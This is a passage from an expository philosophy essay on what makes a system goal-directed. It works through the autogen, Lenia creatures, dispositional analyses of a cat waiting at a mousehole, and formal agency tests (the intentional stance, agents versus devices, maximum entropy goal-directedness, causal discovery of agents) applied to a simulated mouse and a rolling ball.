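The other main objection is that the account never explains why continuing to exist should count as success. García-Valdecasas grants that closure describes how a system keeps itself going, but says supporters merely assume that this is for the good of an individual. Hearts are necessary for heart attacks as well as for circulation, so showing that one thing makes another possible does not show that it is there for that purpose. Supporters can answer this example, since heart attacks do nothing to maintain the heart, but they still have to explain why maintenance is good.

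Cuciniello defends the account against a different objection, that no whole can be both the cause and the effect of itself. Cuciniello takes the whole to be just the network of relations among the constraints, which can stay the same while the material changes. But Cuciniello explicitly does not defend the account's view of norms, calling it "still contentious".

The paper helps to show what kind of norm self-maintenance provides. Suppose a goat is born with two legs and survives. It is defective by the standard of what selection favoured in goats, but if the standard is whether its parts keep it alive, it is on a par with a four-legged goat. The second standard is more forgiving and doesn't depend on reconstructing the past, but it is also narrower. Cuciniello concludes that the simplest version of the account makes teleology scientifically respectable only by reducing purpose to physiological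 self-maintenance.

### Deacon's autogen

The anthropologist Terrence Deacon has tried to explain what would give self-producing chemistry a goal of its own. In *A thermodynamic basis for teleological causality*, he and García-Valdecasas note that self-organizing processes tend to undermine themselves. A ring of catalysts uses up its ingredients, and a flame uses up its wax. Deacon and García-Valdecasas argue that two such processes can restrain each other.

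Deacon's hypothetical example is the *autogen*, which resembles a virus without genes. In García-Valdecasas's description, a ring of catalysts produces, as a by-product, molecules that assemble themselves into a shell. Shells form most readily where the catalysts are most active, so they tend to enclose the catalysts. This halts the reactions before they use up all the ingredients around them. If the shell later breaks where ingredients are plentiful, the reactions start again and build a new shell. If the contents scatter, two autogens may form instead of one.

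For García-Valdecasas, this is where a beneficiary first appears, because the two processes together preserve a whole that neither would preserve alone. Flames and whirlpools do not qualify because they only use up the energy differences that sustain them. But García-Valdecasas objected that proponents of the organisational account take for granted that whatever preserves the whole also benefits it, and a second chemical process does not seem to justify that assumption.

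The autogen is also a difficult case for Heylighen's definition. While its shell is closed, it can be completely inert, keeping its form without any flow of energy. It is far from equilibrium only when it is broken and rebuilding. If it has a goal at all, it has one either only while damaged or even while inert.

### How far ahead a model reaches

Beni and Friston (2024), in *Carving teleology at its joints*, accept goals of a basic kind almost everywhere and propose a way to grade them. They rely on the *free energy principle*, associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, which describes systems that persist as if they were keeping their observations unsurprising. (This "free energy" is a statistical quantity, different from the one that ice minimises.) It is

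F = −log P(o|m) + KL[Q(s) ‖ P(s|o, m)].

Here m is the model attributed to the system, o is what the system observes, s is the hidden causes of the observation, and Q(s) is the system's current estimate of those causes. The first term is the surprise. Using natural logarithms, an observation has a surprise of 0.69 if the model gave it a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if the model gave it 0.01. The second term measures how far the estimate is from the best one available, and is never negative. An animal that feels too warm can reduce F by concluding that it is hot or by walking into the shade.

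Some systems can be described as reducing F only in the present. Others model the consequences of actions they have not taken, and choose among those actions. Beni and Friston's example is a woman with a cup of hot tea. She adds cool milk because she expects it to make the tea drinkable, or she takes a careful sip, risking a slight scald to find out how hot it is. The tea approaches a steady temperature without modeling anything. Beni and Friston place evolution in the same category as the tea, and say that single cells lack advanced agency.

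*E. coli*'s memory covers about the last four seconds, and the bacterium shows no sign of comparing possible futures. When it meets lactose, it begins making some of the proteins it needs for maltose, a sugar it usually meets later on its way through the gut. Selection could have fitted this seemingly predictive response to the usual order of the sugars without giving any cell a model of what comes next.

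The grading is harder to apply than the examples suggest. Beni and Friston call the shallow processes *Markovian*, which means that the future depends only on the present state. But whether a process is Markovian depends on what we include in that state. We need a bacterium's past to predict its future if we record only its position and speed, but not if we also record the tags on its receptors. Nor do we need the tea drinker's past if we include the state of her brain. Beni and Friston don't calculate the depth of any of their examples. *A Matter of Time* adds that pendulums and candles may fit descriptions of this general kind as well as organisms do, so the descriptions alone cannot identify the systems that maintain themselves. It is still useful to ask of any system whether it compares the results of actions before taking them.

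### Creatures without energy

Cool and colleagues raise the opposite objection to Heylighen's criterion, pointing to systems that seem to maintain themselves although nothing in their world corresponds to energy. They studied *Lenia*, a smoother relative of the Game of Life in which each cell of a grid holds a number between 0 and 1. At every step, the computer takes a weighted average of the numbers around each cell, and a fixed rule raises or lowers the cell's number based on that average. Some rules produce blobs, which researchers call creatures, that glide across the grid and keep their shape.

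The team hid patches of the grid from four kinds of creature. Cells near a patch averaged only the visible cells and gave them more weight. If a third of the weight would have fallen on hidden cells, each visible cell counted one and a half times as much. The team ran each creature for up to 2,000 steps from the centre of each of ten layouts, once for each of 360 starting directions.

Three of the four kinds tended to turn away from the hidden patches, which could kill them. O2u avoided them best. It began to turn before a patch reached its body, because its cells' averages cover an area extending some way beyond its body. K6s often slid along the edge of a patch. K4s sometimes collapsed into a pulsing shape, then travelled the other way. The fourth kind, S1s, usually died on contact. Cool and colleagues named the avoidance *agnosiophobia*, fear of the unknown, although nobody had designed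 or evolved the creatures to avoid anything.

To find out why the creatures turned, the team placed a permanent hidden square, three cells wide, on each creature's body, testing every point one at a time. The creature generally turned toward the side opposite the square. The spots where a square caused the sharpest turns lay beside the spots where it killed the creature, and large turns came only after long recoveries in which the creature became badly distorted. S1s had lethal spots along most of its front, which left little room for a disturbance to turn it without killing it.

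Each creature's attractor includes the same shape facing in any direction, so after a disturbance the shape has to recover but the heading can end up anywhere. Similarly, a marble in a circular groove returns to the bottom of the groove, but not necessarily to the same place along it. Cool and colleagues stress that nothing guaranteed the creatures would turn away from a patch instead of toward it.

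They argue that requiring a flow of energy wrongly excludes these creatures, which meet many of the classic criteria for goal-directedness. They would prefer a measure based on the shape of a system's basin of attraction, which would put the ball in a bowl and the Lenia creatures on the same scale. Whether the exclusion is wrong depends on whether the creatures have goals, which is the point in dispute. But the argument does weaken the energy criterion. O2u has no flow of energy, yet it copes with obstacles that would stop the table-tennis ball, which has a flow of energy but behaves like a marble.

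Still, O2u has no sensor that we could fool without harming O2u itself. Its cells detect their surroundings through the same average that makes them grow or decay, so hiding a patch from them also distorts the creature. *E. coli*, by contrast, can swim into a tube of D-fucose without being harmed by the signal itself. Cool and colleagues leave open whether the shape of a basin is enough for a general measure of goal-directedness. A measure that ignored how a system detects a disturbance would miss this difference between O2u and *E. coli*.

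## A cat at an empty mousehole: dispositions

A hungry cat crouches in front of a mousehole for an hour, but no mouse appears and the cat gives up. Most people would say that it was trying to catch a mouse, although it caught nothing and had nothing to chase. Scheffler (1963), in *The Anatomy of Inquiry*, used a cat like this one against theories that identify a system's goal by what the system achieves. Someone who looks only at results can name a goal for Bedau's diseased kidneys, even if it is the wrong one, because the kidneys hold the blood at a steady level, but the cat's waiting produces no result from which to name a goal.

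### Mouse, bird or cream?

One of Scheffler's targets was the British philosopher Richard Braithwaite, who in 1953 explained goal-directed behaviour by plasticity. The philosopher Lowell Nissen later called theories of this kind "trial and success", because an observer has to see systems succeed before crediting them with a goal. But as Tugby points out, a system may never succeed. A machine with badly adjusted feedback can overshoot its target every time and never settle on it. Definitions that require signals from the goal, as Rosenblueth and colleagues' definition of feedback did, also have trouble with the empty mousehole, because there is no mouse to send the signals.

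Braithwaite could have dropped the requirement of success, but Scheffler argued that nothing would then determine which goal the behaviour has. The cat's crouch fits waiting for a mouse, but it also fits waiting for a bird. In *Teleology*, Tugby gives the example of a baby who cries at night while his parents sleep through it. He might have wanted milk, a game or a cuddle. If having a goal consists in a pattern of behaviour, and the baby's behaviour fits several goals equally well, there is no fact about which one he had.

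We would normally settle the matter by asking what the baby or the cat wants. Braithwaite and Nagel could not do that, because they hoped to explain goals without ideas such as wanting and intending, which already involve goals. Andrew Woodfield saw an obvious repair, to consider what the system *would* do as well as what it does. Tugby gives the cat's case as follows: the crouching is directed at catching a mouse if and only if, if a mouse appeared, the cat would catch it by persistent means. For example, if the mouse ran, the cat would chase it before pouncing.

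The claim that the cat would catch a mouse if one appeared is a *counterfactual*, a statement about what would happen in circumstances that don't exist. We can easily test it by releasing a mouse and watching, but it is too strong, because cats miss plenty of mice. We could weaken "would catch" to "would chase", but chasing is already goal-directed. Two animals that run in the same direction from a fire are not chasing each other. To avoid circularity, we would have to describe the chase purely in terms of distances and directions, which is possible but tedious.

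### Finks, antidotes and mimics

A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it and it never breaks. Fragility is a *disposition*, a property defined by what an object would do in certain conditions. Philosophers such as Gilbert Ryle and W. V. Quine held that an object is disposed to do M in conditions C if and only if it would do M if C obtained. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) calls this the simple conditional analysis. From the 1990s, critics produced a series of counterexamples, which Tugby shows closely match those that others had already raised against counterfactual accounts of goals.

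A *fink* removes a disposition at the moment something triggers it. The philosopher C. B. Martin imagined a live wire connected to a device that switches off the power the instant a conductor touches it. The wire is live, but no current would flow if something touched it. In Tugby's version for goals, the cat's owner would offer it salmon as soon as a mouse appeared. The cat would then lose interest in the mouse, so the counterfactual is false, even though the cat was waiting for a mouse until then. Nissen had described a similar case in 1981, in which a person is set on unlocking a door but would give up if the lock looked too intimidating.

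A fink can also give an object a disposition it lacked before. Martin's device, for example, could make a dead wire live whenever something touched it. Similarly, a cat dozing beside a mousehole would jump up and give chase if a mouse ran past, so the counterfactual test counts the cat as hunting even while it dozes.

An *antidote* leaves the disposition in place but blocks its effect. A large enough pile of uranium is disposed to undergo a runaway chain reaction, but boron rods absorb the neutrons that would keep the reaction going. For goals, Tugby adapts an example from Douglas Ehring and imagines a bird of prey whose quarry casts unusual shadows. The shadows disorient the bird, so it keeps missing, although it is still trying to kill.

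A *mimic* produces a disposition's usual effect in something that lacks the disposition. The philosopher David Lewis described a styrofoam dish that is not fragile but makes a distinctive noise when struck. The noise annoys the Hater of Styrofoam, who comes and tears the dish apart, so the dish would break if struck. For goals, Tugby uses another of Scheffler's points about the cat. If a bowl of cream appeared, the cat would go after that too, although it is not waiting for cream.

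The dish case is not much like the cream case. The dish breaks only because somebody else intervenes, whereas the cat really is disposed to go after cream. But most of the cat's many dispositions have nothing to do with why it is crouching by the hole, so it may help to ask what keeps it there. The cat would probably leave if the hole stopped smelling of mice, but it would stay if the kitchen ran out of cream. This is still a counterfactual, though it concerns the cause of the behaviour rather than its outcome. It counts against the idea that the cat is waiting for cream, but we would also need the original counterfactual to distinguish a cat that is hunting from one that just likes the smell.

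### "Unless something interferes"

Lewis proposed a repair in 1997. Finks generally work by changing something inside the object, so he required the object to keep the inner property responsible for the disposition until the effect has time to follow. In Tugby's version for the cat, the cat would catch a mouse if one appeared *and* the cat kept certain psychological and physical properties for long enough. This excludes the salmon, which changes the cat's state of mind. It also gives the right answer about the dozing cat, which would catch nothing if it stayed asleep.

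Tugby doesn't say which properties the cat has to keep. The cat can't keep all of them, since it has to stop crouching to pounce. It has to keep the ones that make it want a mouse, but we can't identify those without already knowing that it wants a mouse. Physicists can identify the relevant property of a live wire without mentioning what the wire is disposed to do, and perhaps neuroscientists will one day be able to do the same for cats.

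In any case, the repair does not deal with antidotes, because the boron rods do not change the uranium and the shadows do not change the bird. Woodfield considered adding that no obstacles are present, but we could never finish a list of all the possible obstacles, such as fog or a closed door. If we instead define an obstacle as anything that stops the cat from catching the mouse, the analysis means only that the cat would catch the mouse unless something stopped it. That is true of any system and any outcome. A marble would roll up to the rim of its bowl unless something stopped it, and gravity does, so by this analysis the marble would have the goal of reaching the rim.

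Appealing to "ideal" or "normal" conditions does not help much. Scheffler also wrote about a dog that is trapped in a cave and paws at the door. If the door opened, the dog would leave, unless bitterly cold air outside made it want to stay. Tugby notes that the ideal conditions for its leaving are just those in which nothing alters or thwarts its goal, so we need to know the goal to recognise them. Kroll's *Teleological Dispositions* (2017) uses an example from Michael Fara to show that normal conditions often include interference. Tired people are disposed to fall asleep, but street noise often keeps them awake.

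Some philosophers defend the simple analysis by denying the counterexamples. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen hold that a glass wrapped in packing material is not disposed to break when struck, only to break when struck without the packing. If we said the same about the cat and the salmon, what the cat is after would depend on whether its owner is standing behind a closed door with a plate of fish, even though the cat knows nothing about this.

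Others are still working on better analyses. Schlosser, in *Lewis' conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised*, offers a version of Lewis's repair that is meant to handle antidotes too. Friend, in *Structural Equations and Analysis of Dispositions*, uses equations that specify how each variable depends on the others. According to *A causal Bayes net analysis of dispositions* (2021), no conditional account could yet deal satisfactorily with all the counterexamples. Tugby considers the project's difficulties a good reason to look at alternatives, but does not claim that it is hopeless for dispositions or for goals.

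### Counting cases

One alternative keeps the counterfactuals but uses many of them at once. *On linking dispositions and conditionals* (Manley and Wasserman, 2008) adds five problems to those of finks and antidotes. In one, called the Achilles' heel, a sturdy concrete block might break only if it landed on one corner, at just the right angle and with exactly the right force. If the next drop happened to be that one, the block would break, but that does not make it fragile. Another is that one glass can be more fragile than another, while a conditional is simply true or false.

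Manley and Wasserman therefore propose that an object is disposed to do M in conditions C if and only if it would do M in a suitable proportion of the cases where C holds. Cases with finks or antidotes still count, but ordinary cases outnumber them.

To apply this to goals, suppose there are 400 cases in which a mouse appears near the cat, 400 in which a bowl of cream appears instead, and 400 in which somebody puts a marble on the side of a bowl. Each set contains four kinds of case, with 100 of each. The numbers are invented.

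| Circumstances | Cat catches mouse | Cat reaches cream | Marble reaches bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in the way | 80 | 100 | 100 |
| The mouse runs, or someone slides the bowl | 50 | 90 | 100 |
| A barrier blocks the direct path | 60 | 80 | 0 |
| The owner offers salmon | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| **Total out of 400** | **200 (50%)** | **280 (70%)** | **300 (75%)** |

The cat scores higher with cream than with the mouse it is waiting for, since cream doesn't run away. The marble scores higher than the cat does with either, partly because salmon doesn't distract it. But if barriers made up 70 percent of the cases and the other circumstances 10 percent each, the cat would score 56 percent for the mouse and the marble only 30 percent. The ranking therefore depends on how much weight we give to barriers. No natural count settles the right weight, because a mouse could appear in infinitely many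 ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same difficulty for dispositions.

What we count as one case also matters. Vetter notes in *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?* that Manley and Wasserman seem to count general types of event, such as a drop from one metre onto a hard floor. A type then counts toward an object's fragility only if the object would break every time, so an object with a 1 percent chance of surviving any drop would not be fragile at all. The cat would score zero out of four, because every row of the table includes cases where it fails to catch the mouse, while the marble would score three. Vetter instead proposes counting individual cases, each described fully enough to have a definite outcome, and the table uses this method.

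Kroll gives an example in which the proportion is misleading. A computer's processor is disposed to overheat when it runs many demanding processes, but its designers know this and fit a fan, so it nearly always stays cool. Similarly, if a cat's owner puts a bell on its collar, birds hear the bell and fly off, so the cat hardly ever catches one. But the owner bought the bell because the cat was after birds. If we set the required proportion low enough to include this cat, we will also include many outcomes that animals reach only by luck.

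### Goals as powers

Realists about *powers*, including Martin and George Molnar, respond to these failures by reversing the order of explanation. They think that dispositions are real properties in their own right, which make the counterfactuals true. On this view, the wire would conduct electricity because it is live, and the cat would pounce because it is after a mouse. Tugby suggests that goal-directedness is itself a power, one that belongs to complex systems and can take effect from many starting points and despite various obstacles. This would explain how a system can have a goal it never reaches, since a power can exist without ever taking effect, just as salt is soluble even if it stays in a dry cupboard forever.

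This assumes that a power is somehow directed at its effect even when the effect never occurs. Realists have three main explanations.

Molnar compared the directedness of powers to *intentionality*, the way a thought is about something, and called it physical intentionality. People can think about unicorns although there are none, and perhaps an electron's charge is similarly directed at attractions and repulsions that never happen. In *Teleology*, Tugby reviews the objections to this comparison and finds many of them strong. One is that a power brings about its effect when something activates it, whereas we can think about a thing without striving for it. Another is that an arrow can be directed at a target without being *about* the target.

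A second group, which includes Alexander Bird and Tugby, explains directedness as a relation between properties. David Armstrong had complained that an unused power seems to point to something that does not exist. On Tugby's view, solubility is related to dissolving in general, not to any particular event, and dissolving in general exists even if nothing ever dissolves. This fits the cat fairly well, since it is waiting for any mouse that comes out, not a particular one. The drawback is that this view requires Platonism, the doctrine that properties exist whether or not anything has them.

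Kroll treats directedness as primitive, meaning that nothing simpler explains it. Salt's solubility in water is a state directed at an end, namely that the salt dissolves when in water. If something activates that disposition, the salt either dissolves at once or begins a process that is directed at its dissolving and would reach that end without interruption. Kroll defends the phrase "without interruption" on the grounds that a process directed at an end has a privileged stage to run to, and an interruption keeps it from reaching that stage. But this makes the phrase informative only by assuming the directedness that earlier analyses tried to explain. Tugby reports that some critics have complained that Kroll's primitive notion is no clearer than that of a disposition.

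None of these theories helps us find out whether the cat is after a mouse or cream, since it has the power to get both. Tugby does distinguish a latent power, like a stored homing missile's, from an active one, like the same missile's after launch, so we can say that only the cat's mouse-catching power is active. But presumably something in the cat's nervous system makes that power active. If that something is an inner representation of a caught mouse, as Okasha's proposal would suggest, it could determine the cat's goal without any irreducible powers.

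Tugby replies that simple devices such as thermostats can have inner representations only in a metaphorical sense. But a cruise control set to 110 kilometres per hour still has that target throughout a climb too steep for the car to exceed 90, even though it fails to reach it, because its second signal specifies 110. We can measure that signal whether or not we call it a representation. Someone could object that a certain voltage stands for 110 only because of how the controller would respond to it at other speeds. That objection brings back a counterfactual, but an engineer can test this one on the circuit at a bench, and it needs no condition about obstacles on the road.

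### Salt, marbles and thresholds

If salt is directed at dissolving, then a marble on the side of a bowl is surely directed at rolling down, so directedness alone does not separate the cat from the marble. Kroll would not object to this, and says that directedness covers much more than goals, including the expansion of the universe. Nancy Cartwright, a philosopher of science, goes further. According to Tugby, she is willing to call all powers goal-directed, in the sense that the nature of each power limits which outcomes it can influence. Hardly anyone would deny that powers have such limits, but if "goal-directed" means only this, we still need another word for what the cat has and the salt lacks.

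Tugby instead distinguishes powers that are merely end-directed, such as those an electron has because of its charge, from goal-directed ones, which are also plastic and persistent. Unlike a homing missile, a rolling marble does not steer back when pushed off course. But a marble in a bowl does come back. Tugby recognises this and asks why we shouldn't count it as goal-directed too, but less so than a missile. The question is then how plastic and persistent a power must be to count as goal-directed. Braithwaite set the threshold low, Nagel suspected that there might be no clear cut-off, and Tugby leans toward a low threshold but leaves the question open.

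The theory of powers may therefore solve the problem of failure, but it does not solve the equilibrium problem. The marble also does not obviously belong near the bottom of the scale. In the invented table, it did at least as well as the cat in every row except the one where a barrier blocked the direct path. A threshold that excludes the marble would have to depend on which kinds of obstacle a system can overcome, not on how often it succeeds. We might require a system to get past barriers by first moving away from its target, which is close to James's test of Romeo. We could adopt that requirement whether or not we believe in powers.

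### Impossible goals

Some goals cannot be reached in any circumstances. Ehring imagined a man, Smith, who tries to accelerate a spaceship beyond the speed of light. It seems odd to credit Smith with a power to do something that physics forbids. Philosophers disagree about whether there are such powers, and Tugby uses Platonism to allow for them. If properties can exist without anything having them, then travelling faster than light may be one of them, and Smith's efforts can be directed at it. Scientists already reason about other properties that nothing could have, such as being completely frictionless.

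This does not obviously extend to goals that are logically impossible. For more than two thousand years, people tried to construct a square with the same area as a given circle, using only a compass and a straightedge. In 1882 Ferdinand von Lindemann proved a result about pi which implies that nobody can do it. Tugby finds it hard to see how a property could exist if it were logically impossible for anything to have it. If people can nevertheless pursue such goals, Tugby concedes, those pursuits may involve a separate form of goal-directedness, perhaps one found only in intentional action. The drawback would be that a missile's pursuit of its target and a person's pursuit of an impossible goal would need different theories.

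Animals and machines can also pursue what they cannot get. A cat will chase the red dot of a laser pointer, which it can never catch. A defender of powers could say that the cat is using its power to catch small prey on something that isn't prey. It is harder to describe a cruise control this way when it is set to 250 kilometres per hour in a car that can do only 180. The controller will keep the throttle wide open, but the car has no power to reach 250. One could credit the controller with a power it would exercise in a faster car, but then its goal does not depend on what its current car can do.

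James's filings also press toward something they can't reach while the card is in the way, but the magnet is there and pulls them. Nothing at 250 kilometres per hour pulls on the car, and no mouse pulls on the cat at the empty hole. The smell of mice may keep the cat there, but the cat isn't after the smell. Something inside the cat and the cruise control must therefore help determine what they aim at, and nothing inside a filing or a marble does that.

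## A simulated mouse: tests by prediction and intervention

People can predict a cat's behaviour quite well without looking inside it. If they assume that the cat wants a mouse, they can guess what it will do if a mouse runs out or somebody blocks the mouse hole. Some philosophers and AI researchers think that having a goal means being predictable in this way. Others look at how a system's behaviour would change if its actions had different results. Both groups have turned their ideas into formulas, which we can try on a world small enough to calculate by hand.

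A simulated mouse starts in the middle of a corridor three squares long. There is cheese on the square to its left or right, with equal probability. The mouse can smell which side the cheese is on, and it moves one square, toward the cheese 90 percent of the time. In a second corridor, a ball starts in the middle, and the floor slopes down into a dip on the left or right, again with equal probability. The ball rolls into the dip every time.

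### The intentional stance

In *True Believers* (1981), the American philosopher Daniel Dennett held that a system has beliefs and desires in the fullest sense if we can predict its behaviour "reliably and voluminously" by treating it as a rational agent. He called this strategy the *intentional stance*. We work out what the system ought to believe and want, given its situation, and predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. Dennett distinguished this from two other ways of predicting what something will do. From the *physical stance*, we use the laws of physics and what the thing is made of. From the *design stance*, we assume that it will work as its designer intended, so we expect an alarm clock to ring at the time it is set for, whether it has a spring or a battery.

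The strategy works on people, most animals and thermostats. An electrician used it to explain to Dennett how to protect a water pump from lightning. The electrician said that lightning always "wants" the best way to the ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking a worse one.

Predicting behaviour from beliefs and desires works perfectly on the ball, if we assume that the ball wants to be in the dip. Dennett answers such cases with the example of a lectern. If we say that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the world and wants to stay there, we correctly predict that it will stay put. But we could already predict that, so the beliefs and desires add nothing. *The Intentional Stance* (2014), a blog post, objects that Dennett is trying to hold two conflicting claims, that having beliefs consists in being successfully treated as having them, and that there are objective limits on when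 we may treat something that way.

Dennett thought the patterns we see from the intentional stance are objective. A passage quoted in *The intentional stance* describes them as "absorbing physical perturbations and variations that might as well be considered random". For example, a man going home to dinner will probably arrive whichever road he takes. But this is simply persistence, and a ball rolling into a dip also gets there if somebody nudges it on the way down.

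*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a stricter condition, that attributing a goal must group together behaviour that physiology does not. An animal looks for food in many different ways, in response to different sights and smells, and probably no single mechanism covers all this behaviour and nothing else. The condition excludes the ball, since a slope and gravity explain everything it does. It may also exclude the mouse in the corridor, because the rule "turn toward the stronger smell" covers nearly everything the mouse can do there, and it would need a bigger environment to show that it met the condition.

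### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, set up a contest between the intentional stance and a mechanical one. They describe a *device* by how it reacts to each input and an *agent* by the goal it pursues, then use Bayes' rule to work out which kind of description the behaviour favours. If the two kinds start out equally probable, then

P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D),

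where A is the average probability that the agent descriptions gave to the observed behaviour, and D is the same for the device descriptions.

One test compared two kinds of description, device and agent, for a triangle that moved around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. A device could respond only to its own last move and to what was in the square ahead, which allowed about 280 trillion sets of reactions. An agent had one of the balloons as its goal and usually took a shortest route there. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds favoured a device by more than 200 million to one. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, they favoured an agent by about 940 to one. They also favoured an agent, by nearly 100,000 to one, when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a blue balloon 36 steps away, because reaching that balloon at all was difficult. A triangle that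 turned whenever it met a wall was classified as a device. One that moved at random was 92 percent likely to be a device, although neither kind of description predicted its moves well.

The results depend heavily on which descriptions are compared. In one run, the triangle headed for a balloon, turned away before reaching it and went to the green one. The odds favored the device descriptions by about a trillion to one if agents had to keep the same goal throughout, but favored the agent descriptions by about 700 trillion to one if agents could switch goals. "Avoid the walls" was not on the list of goals, so the experiment could not show whether that goal described the wall-follower better than a set of reactions did.

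In the corridor, this method cannot distinguish the mouse from the ball. Suppose the mouse finds the cheese in all ten trials, five with the cheese on each side. A device needs two reactions, one for each side, and each has its own unknown reliability. If every reliability from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely, the chance of five successes in a row is 1/6, so the probability of these ten moves under the device descriptions is 1/6 × 1/6, or 1/36. An agent that wants cheese has only one unknown reliability, and the chance of ten successes in a row is 1/11. The probability that the mouse is an agent is therefore 36/47, or 77 percent.

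A ball that rolls into the dip ten times out of ten gets the same result as the mouse, and after 100 trials the calculation gives a 96 percent probability that the ball is an agent. The goal explanation loses its advantage if we replace the two reactions with a single rule, "go to the lower side", which predicts the ball exactly as well as the goal does. But then we should also allow the rule "go to the side that smells of cheese", which predicts the mouse just as well as its goal does.

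### Goal-directedness in bits

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) leaves out the mechanical rival and measures how much better a goal predicts behaviour than random guessing does. Its measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, starts with a candidate goal written as a *utility function*, which gives each outcome a number. For the mouse, we can use 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.

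A mouse can want cheese and be bad at getting it, so the measure allows for every level of competence. At each level, it assumes that the mouse behaves as randomly as possible while still earning the average utility for that level. (This is the "maximum entropy" in the name.) For a single move, this gives

P(cheese side) = e^β / (e^β + e^(−β)),

where β stands for competence. If β is 0, the mouse might as well toss a coin, and as β grows it gets the cheese more and more reliably. We then choose the β that best predicts the actual mouse. For a mouse that takes the cheese side 90 percent of the time, this is ln 3, or about 1.1, which makes the predicted probability exactly 0.9.

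The score is the average logarithm of the probability that this prediction gave to the mouse's moves, minus the same average for a coin toss. In bits, that is

0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1 − log₂ 0.5 = −0.47 + 1 = 0.53.

A mouse that takes the cheese side 80 percent of the time scores 0.28 bits, and one that wanders at random scores 0. For the ball, let the utility be 1 for landing in the dip and −1 for missing it. The best prediction gives the dip a probability of 1, whose logarithm is 0, so the ball scores 0 + 1 = 1 bit, the highest possible score for one choice between two options.

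The ball therefore scores almost twice as high for goal-directedness as the mouse. A longer course would widen the gap because scores add up over a series of moves, so a ball that rolled into ten such dips in turn would score 10 bits. A mouse that avoided the cheese 90 percent of the time would also score 0.53, because predictably avoiding the cheese raises the score as much as predictably seeking it. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead.

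They interpret the score as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a purely random one. (A *policy* is the rule by which a system's action depends on its situation.) On this reading, the score is right about the ball, which doesn't move at random. But the ball's movement could be explained by a slope instead of a goal, and the score doesn't compare those two explanations. Lee and McShea's persistence score ranked a falling stone above a bacterium for much the same reason, since predictability shows only that a system gets somewhere reliably. Adding the slope to the comparison would only produce a tie, as the single rule did for agents and devices.

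### Changing what the actions do

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, propose to break such ties by experiment. They define agents as systems that would adopt a different policy if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. They object that the method of Orseau and colleagues might count the rock as an agent, because it considers only what a system actually does. Like the counterfactual analyses of the cat at the mousehole, the new definition depends on what would happen in other circumstances, specifically those in which the system's actions have different effects.

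The simulated mouse is on ice. It chooses left or right without knowing where the cheese is, but the cheese is on the right in 90 percent of trials. A quarter of the time, the mouse slides the opposite way. If it chooses right, it gets the cheese with a probability of 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and if it chooses left, with a probability of 0.3. Now suppose the ice gets worse, so that the mouse slides the opposite way three quarters of the time. The cheese is still on the right in 90 percent of trials, but choosing left now succeeds 70 percent of the time. A mouse that seeks the cheese and has had time to learn this will start choosing left.

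We can do something similar with the ball by putting the dip on the right, behind a low ridge, and sloping the floor next to the ball gently left into a dead end. The ball rolls left every time, even after a thousand trials. Like James's iron filings behind their card, it never gets past the obstacle. A mouse soon climbs over the ridge if there is cheese behind it.

The ball does respond when we move the dip from one side to the other with no ridge in the way, so a careless experimenter might conclude that it passes the test. Kenton and colleagues rule this out by also requiring that the response vanish when the action no longer affects what follows. Suppose a hand catches the ball after it has rolled a centimetre and always puts it on the left-hand square. The ball will still set off toward the dip, wherever that is, because the slope pushes it. A mouse in the same position gains nothing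 by heading for the cheese, so in theory it should stop adjusting its direction to the smell.

Real animals often fail this kind of test. In 1986 the psychologist Wayne Hershberger put young chicks in a runway where the food bowl moved away twice as fast as they approached it, and came toward them if they ran from it. The chicks kept chasing it. By the definition, they were not behaving as agents, yet few people would deny that they were after the food. *Literature Review on Goal-Directedness* describes a related distinction in psychology between habits, which are automatic and inflexible, and goal-directed behaviour, which takes more thought and can adapt. In those terms, the chicks' running was something like a habit, though it had an obvious aim.

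Kenton and colleagues can reply that their test requires a system to be aware of the change, and that the chicks never worked out how the bowl moved. But if unawareness always excuses a failure to adapt, it also excuses the ball's failure. A better reply is that chicks do adapt to many other changes, such as a bowl that moves permanently to the other end of the runway, whereas experience never helps a ball get over a ridge.

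### Counting the makers

Suppose someone alters a house's heating so that the boiler cools the rooms instead of warming them. On a cold morning the thermostat turns the boiler on as usual and keeps it on as the house gets colder. The thermostat never adapts, so it is not an agent by this definition. But if its designers had known about the change, they would have wired it the other way round, so Kenton and colleagues say that the thermostat *together with the process that created it* is an agent. They say the same about a policy that a computer has learned by trial and error. Once training has finished and the policy is frozen, it generally won't adapt to new rules, but training under those rules would have produced a different policy. They think simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them.

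On this view, the mouse passes the test in two ways. It can learn during its own life, and natural selection would have given it different tastes if the smell of cheese had usually led to poison.

The same ball in an identical corridor can pass or fail depending on how the floor was formed years earlier. If rain wore the dip into a rock, the ball fails, because nothing in the dip's history would have gone differently to get balls into it. If a toymaker shaped the floor so that balls would end up in the dip, the ball, the floor and the toymaker together pass, because the toymaker would have shaped the floor differently had balls rolled uphill. Filan's bottle cap also passes if we count the factory.

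If we leave out the makers, however, the test excludes too much. If we reverse the connection to a torpedo's rudder, the torpedo will turn away from the ship every time it detects the ship's sound. If we reverse the linkage on Watt's governor, the engine will race or stall. Neither device ever corrects the reversal, so both fail the test, as the thermostat does. The causal test solves half of the equilibrium problem, since it excludes the ball, but guided machines pass only if we also consider the people who built them. The test seems to pick out systems that can learn or plan, a narrower group than those that pursue an outcome.

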